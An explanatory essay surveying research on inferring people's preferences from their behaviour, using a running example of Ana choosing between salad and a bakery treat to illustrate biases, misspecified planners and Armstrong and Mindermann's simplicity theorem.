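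A robot that mistakes a person's learning for random error can keep her stuck with a worse option. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that intercepts a person's choice and may substitute another. If she already knows what she likes and slips at random, the robot does well to pick her most frequent choice. If she is still learning and always picks whatever has been best so far, the same strategy can leave both of them stuck on the wrong option. For example, Ana tries a new dish once, on a day when it is badly cooked, and goes back to soup. The robot then orders soup because she usually asks for it, and she never finds out that the dish is normally better.

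Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn badly on their own can be easier to help. Suppose someone repeats a choice after it succeeds and switches after it fails. Alone, she never settles on the best option. But the robot can infer from each choice whether the previous one succeeded, so it can do as well as the best possible learner who saw the rewards directly.

An observer may also be able to change the rewards. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the observer can pay no-regret learners for particular actions and steer them to the best outcome without knowing their rewards in advance. If Ana always walks by the river but takes the hill once somebody offers her two euros, the observer learns how strongly she prefers the river, which could not be learned just by watching her walk there.

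## What happens when people err in systematic ways?

If Ana errs at random, she will still choose her preferred option most often, and an observer who sees enough of her choices will identify it. A bias pushes her in the same direction every time, so an observer who allows only for random noise will mistake it for a preference, and more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

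### A bakery on the way to lunch

The planners so far discount every reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Much research in psychology suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. In a simple version of this "hyperbolic" discounting, a reward u currently has

value = u / (1 + delay).

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A constant discount factor rules out this reversal, because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies their values by the same number.

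Suppose Ana walks to a salad bar and passes a bakery one step before it. A treat from the bakery is worth 6 to her, and the salad is worth 10.

| Steps to the bakery | Value of the treat | Value of the salad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 |

Ana sets out to get the salad but comes back with the treat. If she had a constant discount factor of 0.9, the salad would be worth 9 to her at the bakery door, and she would keep walking.

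An observer who assumes that constant factor, and Boltzmann noise with β = 3, will find the true rewards hard to believe, because under these assumptions they imply that Ana would buy the treat only about once in 8,100 days. If the treat were worth 1 unit more than the discounted salad, she would buy it on 95 days in 100. An observer who started with odds of a million to one in favour of the true rewards would find this alternative more probable by the second day. A prior about food cannot help for long, because the error is in the likelihood.

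The observer needs a prior over planners that gives some weight to hyperbolic discounting. With β = 3 and the true rewards, an Ana who discounts hyperbolically also buys the treat on 95 days in 100. If the observer sees her only at the bakery, hyperbolic discounting and a preference for treats predict the same behaviour, so any extra penalty on biases, even one bit, makes the observer favour "Ana prefers treats".

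Choices Ana makes in advance break the tie. Suppose that on some days she orders lunch from her desk, three steps before she could have the treat. The hyperbolic planner orders the salad on 82% of those days. If Ana orders ten salads from her desk and buys ten treats at the bakery, encoding her choices under this planner takes 3.6 bits. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, whichever option is better at the bakery is also better at the desk, so encoding the same choices takes at least 19.6 bits whatever the rewards are. By the earlier trade-off between noise and complexity, the bias is worth adding if it takes fewer than 16 bits to describe. But a longer reward function, in which a treat is worth more when Ana can smell it, could fit her choices just as well. The next section discusses whether we can use simplicity to choose between such explanations.

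Calling the salad her real preference assumes that the undiscounted rewards are the ones that count. That is a normative assumption that behaviour cannot establish, and Ana might disagree with it when she is at the bakery door.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and his co-authors considered people such as a smoker who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict such a person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and his co-authors therefore infer the person's rewards together with their beliefs, discounting and noise. In their model, a reward worth u immediately is worth u / (1 + k × delay) when delayed, where k is unknown. The person may also have false beliefs, which they update by Bayes' rule as they observe their surroundings.

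The observer must also work out whether the person anticipates their own reversals. Suppose a back street avoids the bakery but takes one step more to reach the salad bar. Three steps before the bakery, Ana values the salad by this route at 10/6, or about 1.67. A "naive" Ana expects to keep judging the options as she does now, so she takes the main street expecting a salad worth 2, and ends up with the treat. A "sophisticated" Ana knows that the main street ends in a treat, worth only 1.5 from here, so she takes the back street. An observer who allows only for noise would think that she took the detour by mistake or that she likes walking.

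Evans and colleagues gave every component an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. They did not deliberately penalise biases, but applying Bayes' rule still produces a penalty. With k = 1 and a treat worth 6, the temptation story requires the salad to be worth more than 7.5, or Ana would not set out for it, and less than 12, or she would not give in. If the observer's prior for the salad is uniform between 0 and 20, this range has a probability of 0.225, a penalty of about 2.2 bits.

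The same thing happened in one of their examples. A person passes up the nearer of two doughnut shops and heads for a vegetarian café, but turns into the second doughnut shop just before reaching the café. Temptation explains this walk only for a narrow range of rewards, so two other explanations scored higher: that the person did not know the nearer shop was open, and that they preferred the second shop.

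More episodes can change which explanation is more probable. In another example, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by a detour that avoided the doughnut shop. A model with noise but no time inconsistency implies that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. This probability rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy behaviour, because noise became a less likely explanation for the detour. A penalty on time inconsistency would lower it, and a modest penalty could reverse the conclusion, since 0.59 means odds of less than three to two.

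The researchers compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people earlier episodes in which the walker had preferred the café, followed by the walks that ended with the walker giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation in both cases. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. Of four categories of explanation, the three they gave most often were also the three that scored highest in the model.

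In the last experiment, 50 people judged the episodes with two doughnut meals and one café meal, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. It shows that many people look beyond the most frequent choice, but not that they are right to. The researchers also want a better standard than human judgement for testing such algorithms.

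### When planning itself is hard

A person can also fail without any temptation or false belief, because nobody can plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. In one test, a player wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. A short-sighted player may use their only key to get closer to the blue gem, then find too late that they needed two more keys from elsewhere to reach it.

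In their model, the player starts a new search whenever the current plan runs out or something unexpected happens:

1. The player draws a search budget, which is the largest number of situations they will consider before acting.
2. They explore possible moves, favouring those with a low estimated total cost, meaning the steps taken so far plus a rough guess of the steps remaining. Some randomness enters here.
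3. When the budget runs out, they carry out the plan that leads to the last situation they considered.

The prior on the budget is a negative binomial distribution. With the settings in the main tests, its mean is 38 situations, and the probability of much longer searches falls exponentially with their length. All goals have equal prior probability. The budget prior penalises mental effort instead of error, so a careful plan that needs a long search can be less probable than a careless one.

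The observer's algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the player's actions have gone beyond it, and discards guesses that no longer fit those actions. It therefore doesn't have to work out the best way to reach every goal from every position, which Bayesian IRL normally requires.

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths, six of them flawed, and judged which gem the player wanted. The limited-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann noise. On one path, the player turned back to fetch a second key that only the blue gem required. The judges and the limited-planning model switched to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL continued to give the yellow one a high probability, because under Boltzmann noise people quite often undo their steps.

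However, a method can resemble human judgement without being accurate. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a path. The last column is for a version of Bayesian IRL that was given all the test paths in advance and concentrated its computation on them.

| Task | Limited planning | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
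| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with keys, 3 goals | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL failed on the larger tasks mostly because its calculations had not converged. The version with advance access did better than the limited-planning method on all four tasks, although nobody could use it in practice. Much of the limited-planning method's advantage at this stage therefore came from needing less computation rather than from modelling mistakes more accurately. Earlier, after a quarter of the steps, the limited-planning method beat the version with advance access on three of the four tasks. But the flawed paths in these tests came from the same planning model that the method assumed.

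Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on other players. When simulated players had an average budget of 8 situations instead of the assumed 38, accuracy in the maze fell from 73% to 53%. On paths from five real people, accuracy was 79% in the maze (33% for random guessing) and 73% in the word task (20% for random guessing). So the prior on effort matters, but the observer doesn't have to get it exactly right.

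### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and an observer who assumes the wrong one can badly misjudge what a person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

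Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify the reward function, because somebody who maximises a reward function acts exactly like somebody who minimises its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, and can learn the planner from those, or that the person is close to optimal.

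They represented the planner with a neural network designed to imitate step-by-step planning. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

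The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Five had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, or overconfidence or underconfidence that the most likely outcome of a move would happen. A sixth was a perfect planner, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrated policies. In the version that used known rewards, the rewards were given for 7,000 of them. Each score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

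| Simulated person | Assume perfect planner | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner from known rewards | Learn both, starting near optimal | Learn both, no such start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 2.6 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |
| Noisy overconfident planner | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
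| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's imperfect planning lowered all these scores. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planner and assumed that the person was perfect, the score was 98.1% for people who really were perfect planners. For the five biased people without noise, it was between 87.5% and 98.9%, higher in every case than the score from learning their bias. Shah and colleagues suspect that the exact planner did well in these grids despite the wrong assumption because most of the biased people still reached the best square eventually, and an observer who knows where that square is can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. But the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% for a person with Boltzmann noise.

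The last column of the table matters most for the role of priors. Without a near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. They scored the same 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that they hardly depended on the demonstrations. Yet these runs predicted people's moves better than the runs with a near-optimal start. With the walls moved and the rewards unchanged, they predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64%. Choosing between the methods by prediction accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at inferring what people want.

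A simplicity penalty did not prevent this. In all these experiments, Shah and colleagues penalised large weights in the planning network, a crude preference for simple planners, but did not penalise the rewards. The assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want, which acts as a prior centred on the perfect planner, made the inference work.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

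No planner an observer writes down will describe a person exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from this premise and examines whether a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct rewards.

The answer depends on how one measures the error in a reward function. According to Skalse and Abate, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the straight-line distance between the true and inferred rewards. Ana's rewards for the hill street, the river path and the coffee are (−1, 6, 10). Multiplying them by 10 moves them a distance of 105 without changing which route is better. If the original rewards were a hundred times smaller, flipping all their signs would move them only 0.23 but reverse every preference.

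Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, and many of their results require the fit to worsen steeply in every direction away from it. Potential shaping violates both assumptions because it changes the reward function without changing how well it fits. A prior can make one of these equally well-fitting reward functions the most probable, but then the prior alone determines which one.

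Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask whether the true and inferred rewards have the same best policies, or the same ranking of all policies. They suppose the observer has unlimited data and may settle on any reward function that fits it. The results below are for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality.

| What the observer gets wrong | Same best policies guaranteed? | Same ranking of all policies guaranteed? |
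|---|---|---|
| β | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, if the best actions are still the most frequent | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The probabilities of outcomes | No | No |

An error in β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Other forms of noise also leave the best policy unchanged if every action has some probability and the best actions have the highest. Ana at the bakery doesn't meet this condition because she usually buys the treat. Any error can mislead an observer who assumes perfect planning.

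The discount factor is the more surprising case. Suppose Ana's real factor on her walk to work is 0.8, but the observer believes it is 0.9. With her true rewards and β = 1, the hill route is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7 and the river path 6, so she climbs the hill on 73 mornings in 100. The observer looks for rewards that make the hill route 1 unit better at a discount factor of 0.9, and finds many, including these two:

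| Hill, river, coffee | Hill route at 0.9 | Hill route at 0.8 | River path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 0 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| −20, 6, 30 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Both reward functions fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumed discount factor, but they recommend different routes under the real one. The mechanism is potential shaping. Moving reward from the climb to the coffee requires compensation for the delay, and the amount required at a discount factor of 0.9 differs from the amount required at 0.8.

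If the observer also plans with a discount factor of 0.9, the two errors cancel on the old map, and Ana gets the right route. The inferred rewards cause harm when somebody corrects the discount factor without inferring the rewards again, or applies the rewards to a different map.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. This holds for every planner that potential shaping does not affect, in any environment where actions make a difference.

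The proof allows rewards of any size. If Ana's real discount factor were 0.899 and the observer still assumed 0.9, each unit of reward for the coffee would distort the comparison by only 0.001. Reversing a 1-unit advantage would take a coffee reward above 1,000. A prior that gives very little weight to rewards that large would therefore make small errors in the discount factor mostly harmless in this example, though it would not help much with an error as large as 0.1.

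Errors about the probabilities of outcomes work similarly. Suppose the observer thinks Ana expects the café to be open half the time, when she actually expects nine times in ten. A reward of 10 if it is open and −6 if it is closed averages 2 under the observer's assumption, and so does a reward of −6 if it is open and 10 if it is closed. Under Ana's real expectations, the averages are 8.4 and −4.4. An observer who assumes that people know the odds makes this kind of error when they are overconfident or hold false beliefs.

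Even when two planners always produce almost the same behaviour, an observer who mistakes one for the other can infer the opposite of a person's real preference. For example, with β = 1, somebody who prefers soup to salad by 0.01 chooses soup 50.25% of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate concede that this case alone isn't very worrying, and a wrong guess would make almost no difference to the person. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, plus a tiny part that does.

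Both papers consider the effect of a prior. If the true reward function probably belongs to a restricted set, such as sparse or low-complexity rewards, and the observer searches only that set, the planner only has to be safe within it. Skalse and Abate give the extreme example of reward functions that reward a single transition, for which an error in the discount factor no longer changes the best policy. A simplicity bias can therefore protect the observer, but only if the person's wants are simple in the chosen sense. The 2024 paper left open whether an observer who correctly assumes hyperbolic discounting, but gets its rate wrong, faces the same difficulty.

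### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

An observer who understands a bias can learn more from it than from faultless behaviour. If Ana had a constant discount factor of 0.9 and always walked past the bakery, an observer who knew that the treat was worth 6 would learn only that the salad was worth more than 6.67, with no upper limit. If the observer instead knows that she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, her reversal shows that the salad is worth between 7.5 and 12.

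Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this systematically. Perfect planning satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Altering one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of irrational planner.

| Part of the equation | Irrational planners |
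|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism; an exaggerated or diminished sense of control |
| The reward R | Loss aversion, with diminishing sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring mainly about the best moment |
| The discounting | A low discount factor; a short horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

One study measured how much probability an observer with a correct model of the planner gave to the true reward function after seeing up to 30 steps of behaviour in random ten-state environments. For seven of the eight irrational planners, all except loss aversion, at least one setting of the bias led to better inferences than perfect planning did. Extreme settings often made the inferences worse.

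They also proved that the advantage can be as large as information theory allows. Suppose an observer knows that Ana prefers soup to salad by 1, 2 or 3 units. If Ana plans perfectly, she has soup every day in all three cases, so the observer learns nothing. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she has soup 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the observer can eventually identify the difference exactly.

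In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two others, and the observer considered four equally probable reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed 1 bit. In this second group, drivers who valued speed highly enough went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the rest merged.

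This benefit depends on knowing the planner. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann noise for everybody, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior alone. An observer who had never watched Ana at the bakery might give even odds to salad and treats, but one who watched for ten days and assumed only noise would be almost certain of the wrong answer. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond their planning horizon, and the observer concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the larger one.

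An approximately correct planner was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did one who mistook a short horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor, which covers the worst case over all reward functions. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues considered only 64 reward functions, each with rewards in at most three states. Their observers benefited from this strong and correct prior, which probably excluded most of the shaped alternatives that produce the worst case.

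The observer can assign prior probabilities to several planners instead of choosing one in advance. A 1% prior on a particular bias gives that hypothesis a penalty of 6.6 bits, which evidence can offset if the planners predict different behaviour in situations the observer can see. All of these experiments used simulated people, because there is no way to check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

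### Bounding mistakes instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not specify how people err. The observer sets only an upper limit on each person's regret. A person's feasible set contains the reward functions under which their regret is within this limit, and the observer keeps the reward functions that are in everyone's set.

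To fix the scale, all rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. If we ignore the one-step delay, Ana's rewards of 6 for the treat and 10 for the salad become 0.375 and 0.625. She always buys the treat, so her regret is 0.25. If the observer declares a regret limit of 0.25, the salad's reward can be anything from 0 to 0.625, which just includes the true value. If her colleague Ben has the same tastes but always gets the salad, and the observer declares a limit of 0.05 for him, the salad's reward must be at least 0.475. The joint feasible set then runs from 0.475 to 0.625. Neither limit includes a description of temptation, noise or planning.

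Adding people can only shrink the joint set. Kim and colleagues proved that the worst remaining error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best behaviour and their declared limits are low. It can also be small when nobody acts nearly optimally, if the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough and the limits are close to their actual regret. Ana's bad habit, for example, gives precise information about the reward when her limit is tight.

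They also compared the feasible-set method with two that use a single likelihood for all the data: maximum-entropy IRL with a separate β for each person, and a method based on rankings of the demonstrators. For each, they constructed records from which the feasible-set method would get arbitrarily close to the right answer while the other method's error stayed above a fixed amount. One reason is that a likelihood tends to favour whatever people do most often. Nine more people with Ana's habit and limit would leave the feasible set unchanged but would strongly affect a likelihood. Experiments on grids and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory.

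The set still contains uninformative reward functions, because no limit on regret can exclude one that gives everything the same reward. To choose among the functions in the set, Kim and colleagues use an idea related to Lazzati and Metelli's average reward. A simplicity prior would do badly here because it would favour the constant reward function, which has a very short description.

The declared limits replace the prior over biases used in the other methods, but they rule out rewards entirely instead of making them less likely. If the observer declares a limit of 0.1 for Ana, the salad's reward can be at most 0.55. The joint set then runs from 0.475 to 0.55, which excludes the true reward, and no further demonstrations can restore it. If the observer cautiously sets the limit at 1, the observer learns nothing from Ana's behaviour. To set a useful limit, someone must already know roughly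 how much she loses by buying the treat, which requires some knowledge of what she wants.

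## Can the simplest explanation of behaviour give the wrong reward?

The methods in the previous section all restrict the planner, by listing a few possible biases, assuming that the person is close to optimal, or setting a limit on her regret. An observer could instead allow every conceivable planner and choose the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is unreliable. Whatever the person does, some explanations within a constant number of bits of the simplest give no sensible account of what she wants.

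### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has all possible data. The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she will never face. The policy is deterministic, so she always does the same thing in the same state. This assumption loses little generality, because a state can include everything that has happened to her so far, and a deterministic policy can imitate randomness. Rewards lie between −1 and 1.

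A planner is any function from reward functions to policies. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right pair among the compatible ones, and watching the person for longer cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything she does.

For example, suppose Ana orders lunch in only two situations. Her entire policy is to order the salad at her desk and buy the treat at the bakery door. In the previous section, the explanation was hyperbolic discounting, with rewards of 6 for the treat and 10 for the salad. Dividing these by 10 to fit the allowed range gives 0.6 and 1. We call this planner and these rewards the true pair, but the observer doesn't know that they are the true ones.

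Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its input and always returns π proves this. Ana's lunches are therefore compatible with a love of salad, a hatred of salad, or a desire unrelated to food. Her policy rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could not produce it from any reward function.

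This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping. If the observer knows that Ana plans perfectly, watching her in enough different environments will reveal her rewards up to harmless rescaling. When the café closes and she switches to the river path, the observer learns that she had been climbing the hill for the coffee. But that inference relies on her planning sensibly. If the planner is unknown, the observer can treat each new environment as extra states, and the theorem still applies to the larger policy.

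In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. An observer with no prior over planners has no likelihood, and so cannot apply Bayes' rule.

An early forum statement of the argument, *Humans have no values*, gives an example in which the observer knows even the agent's program. A machine has two buttons, 0 and 1. It keeps pressing button 0, but changes to the other button whenever somebody presses a separate switch. The same program fits three descriptions of what the machine wants. It may want to press button 0, and the switch forces it to do otherwise, as brain surgery might. It may want to press button 1, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it wants.

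### Losing at least half

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who can't identify the reward function also can't find a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. They adapt a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which concerns a robot whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot with a sensor that short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. If the signal could be wrong in any way, then for every policy there is some possible true reward function under which the robot's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's behaviour replaces the signal and her planner replaces the fault.

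The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative. Both are compatible with everything the observer has seen, so the observer follows the same policy whichever is true. If that policy earns V under R, it earns −V under −R. Let M be the most that any policy earns under R and m the least. The most that any policy earns under −R is then −m, so the two regrets add up to

(M − V) + (−m + V) = M − m.

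At least one of them must be half of M − m or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy under R, and choosing the R for which it is largest gives the bound. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so their mirror image of R is 1 − R.)

Suppose the observer must order one of two lunches for Ana. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when one lunch has a reward of 1, the other has −1, and the observer orders the wrong one. Choosing by coin toss keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Knowing Ana's whole policy therefore doesn't let the observer guarantee a lower expected regret.

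The bound assumes that every reward function and every planner is possible, and that the observer cares about the worst case. It doesn't limit the average regret of an observer who has a prior. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if any fault is possible, the signal has no real connection to the true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the signal and the true reward are related.

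The first of these assumptions is stronger than necessary. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a more general theorem, based on the fact that no policy can do well under both a typical reward function and its inverse. In one example, an agent moves between two states without knowing which one has a reward. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward.

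A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that the paper's "no free lunch" theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and that the result about simplicity was the main contribution. Similar theorems hold in other areas of machine learning, where researchers usually get around them by giving simple hypotheses more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann make the surprising claim that this doesn't work when inferring reward functions from behaviour.

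### Three degenerate pairs

They construct three planner-reward pairs that reproduce any given policy exactly.

Three pairs of a planner and a reward function each produce the person's policy π. The first combines the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to the action π prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action. The third negates both parts of the second, so its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action.

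The table gives these pairs for Ana, together with the true one.

| Planner | Salad from desk | Treat from desk | Salad at door | Treat at door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by one plus the delay, takes the highest (true) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignores the rewards and returns Ana's policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

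All four produce salad at the desk and the treat at the door, but an observer who used them to choose Ana's lunch would order different things. Under the true rewards, she should have the salad both times, if we ignore the delay as before. Under the zero reward, it makes no difference what she eats. Under "do what you did", the observer would repeat her own choices, including the treat she buys on impulse. Under the negative of that reward, the observer would order her a treat at the desk and a salad at the door.

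The second pair doesn't depend on short-sightedness. Ana's own policy earns 1, the maximum, at every step under "do what you did", so a planner that looks arbitrarily far ahead would also follow that policy. An observer who insists that people never make mistakes gets this pair.

### Why they are among the simplest

In the canteen and bakery examples, a good explanation was shorter than the record of behaviour it explained. "Do what you did" looks like a poor explanation by this standard, because its reward function appears to be a list of everything the person does. For someone who faces a thousand situations, we might expect that list to be much longer than "she likes salad and discounts hyperbolically".

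But the Kolmogorov complexity of the list is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and that program doesn't have to contain every entry. It can work out what a hyperbolic discounter who likes salad would do, then give that behaviour a reward of 1. If the true pair is a short description of Ana's behaviour, the degenerate pair can include that description and be almost as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with six basic operations.

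| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| f₁ | Attaches the zero reward to a planner |
| f₂ | Attaches the greedy planner to a reward function |
| f₃ | Applies a planner to a reward function, giving a policy |
| f₄ | Puts a minus sign in front of both a planner and its reward function |
| f₅ | Turns a policy into the planner that always returns it |
| f₆ | Turns a policy into its "do what you did" reward function |

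Applying f₃ to any compatible pair gives the policy. Applying f₅ and then f₁ to the policy gives the indifferent planner with the zero reward. Applying f₆ and then f₂ to the policy gives the greedy pair, and f₄ then turns this pair into its negative. Each operation should take only a short program. For example, the greedy planner needs a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far.

A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these three constructions, nor f₄ on its own, lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. Suppose the language is c-reasonable and the simplest pair compatible with Ana's policy has complexity k bits. Each construction turns that pair into a degenerate pair with complexity at most k + c. The degenerate pairs are also compatible with her policy, so none can have complexity below k. All three therefore have complexities between k and k + c.

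The constant c depends on the language but not on the person. Ana's policy for her two lunches takes only two bits to write down, so a difference of c bits could be most of the description. The theorem is meant for policies like one covering a whole human life, where the same difference would be negligible compared with the total.

### Changing every sign

The last construction, f₄, works on the true pair as well. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so

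(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a planner and reward function explain a person's behaviour, so do their negatives. Ana's negated planner still divides each reward by one plus the delay, but it chooses the option with the lowest result. Her negated rewards are −1 for the salad and −0.6 for the treat. From the desk, with delays of 4 and 3 steps, these become −0.2 and −0.15, so she orders the salad. At the door they become −0.5 and −0.6, so she buys the treat. Under this explanation, Ana hates both foods, salad more than treats, and consistently chooses the option that seems worse to her at the time.

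In a c-reasonable language, the negated pair is at most c bits more complex than the original. Negating it again restores the original, so the same bound applies in reverse and the two complexities differ by at most c bits. This holds even if nobody knows the true pair. The negated pair also poses a different problem from the three degenerate pairs, because its planner can be as detailed as a realistic model of a person, including every bias.

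A simplicity test that ignores differences of up to c bits therefore cannot rule out either R or −R, the two reward functions that the proof of the half-maximal bound requires. An observer who wants to guard against both still faces a worst-case loss of at least half the maximum. Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions because of this ambiguity when they learned planners from data.

### What is proved

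The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity, but the true pair may still be the simplest.

Suppose c is 20 and Ana's true pair takes 300 bits. If that is the shortest of all the compatible pairs, the degenerate pairs take at most 320 bits, and a simplicity prior could make the true pair up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as each of them. But if a quite different program generates the same behaviour and shortens the degenerate pairs to 270 bits, each of them is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as probable as the true pair. Both cases are consistent with the theorem, which limits the odds in favour of the true pair over each degenerate pair to 2^c but sets no limit on the odds the other way. Between the true pair and its negative, the limit is 2^c in both directions.

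In the informal summary of their results, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and say that some degenerate pairs are less complex than any reasonable account of a person. They argue for this separately and call it a conjecture. The next section covers it.

Odds of 2^c can still be enormous, so the size of c matters. The paper gives no figure, though the same NIPS reviewer had asked for an upper bound on a similar constant in an earlier draft. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects some estimates for related constants. Kolmogorov expected sensible languages to disagree about an object's complexity by hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin pointed out that where complexity appears in an exponent, as it does in a simplicity prior, a difference of only tens of bits is acceptable in practice.

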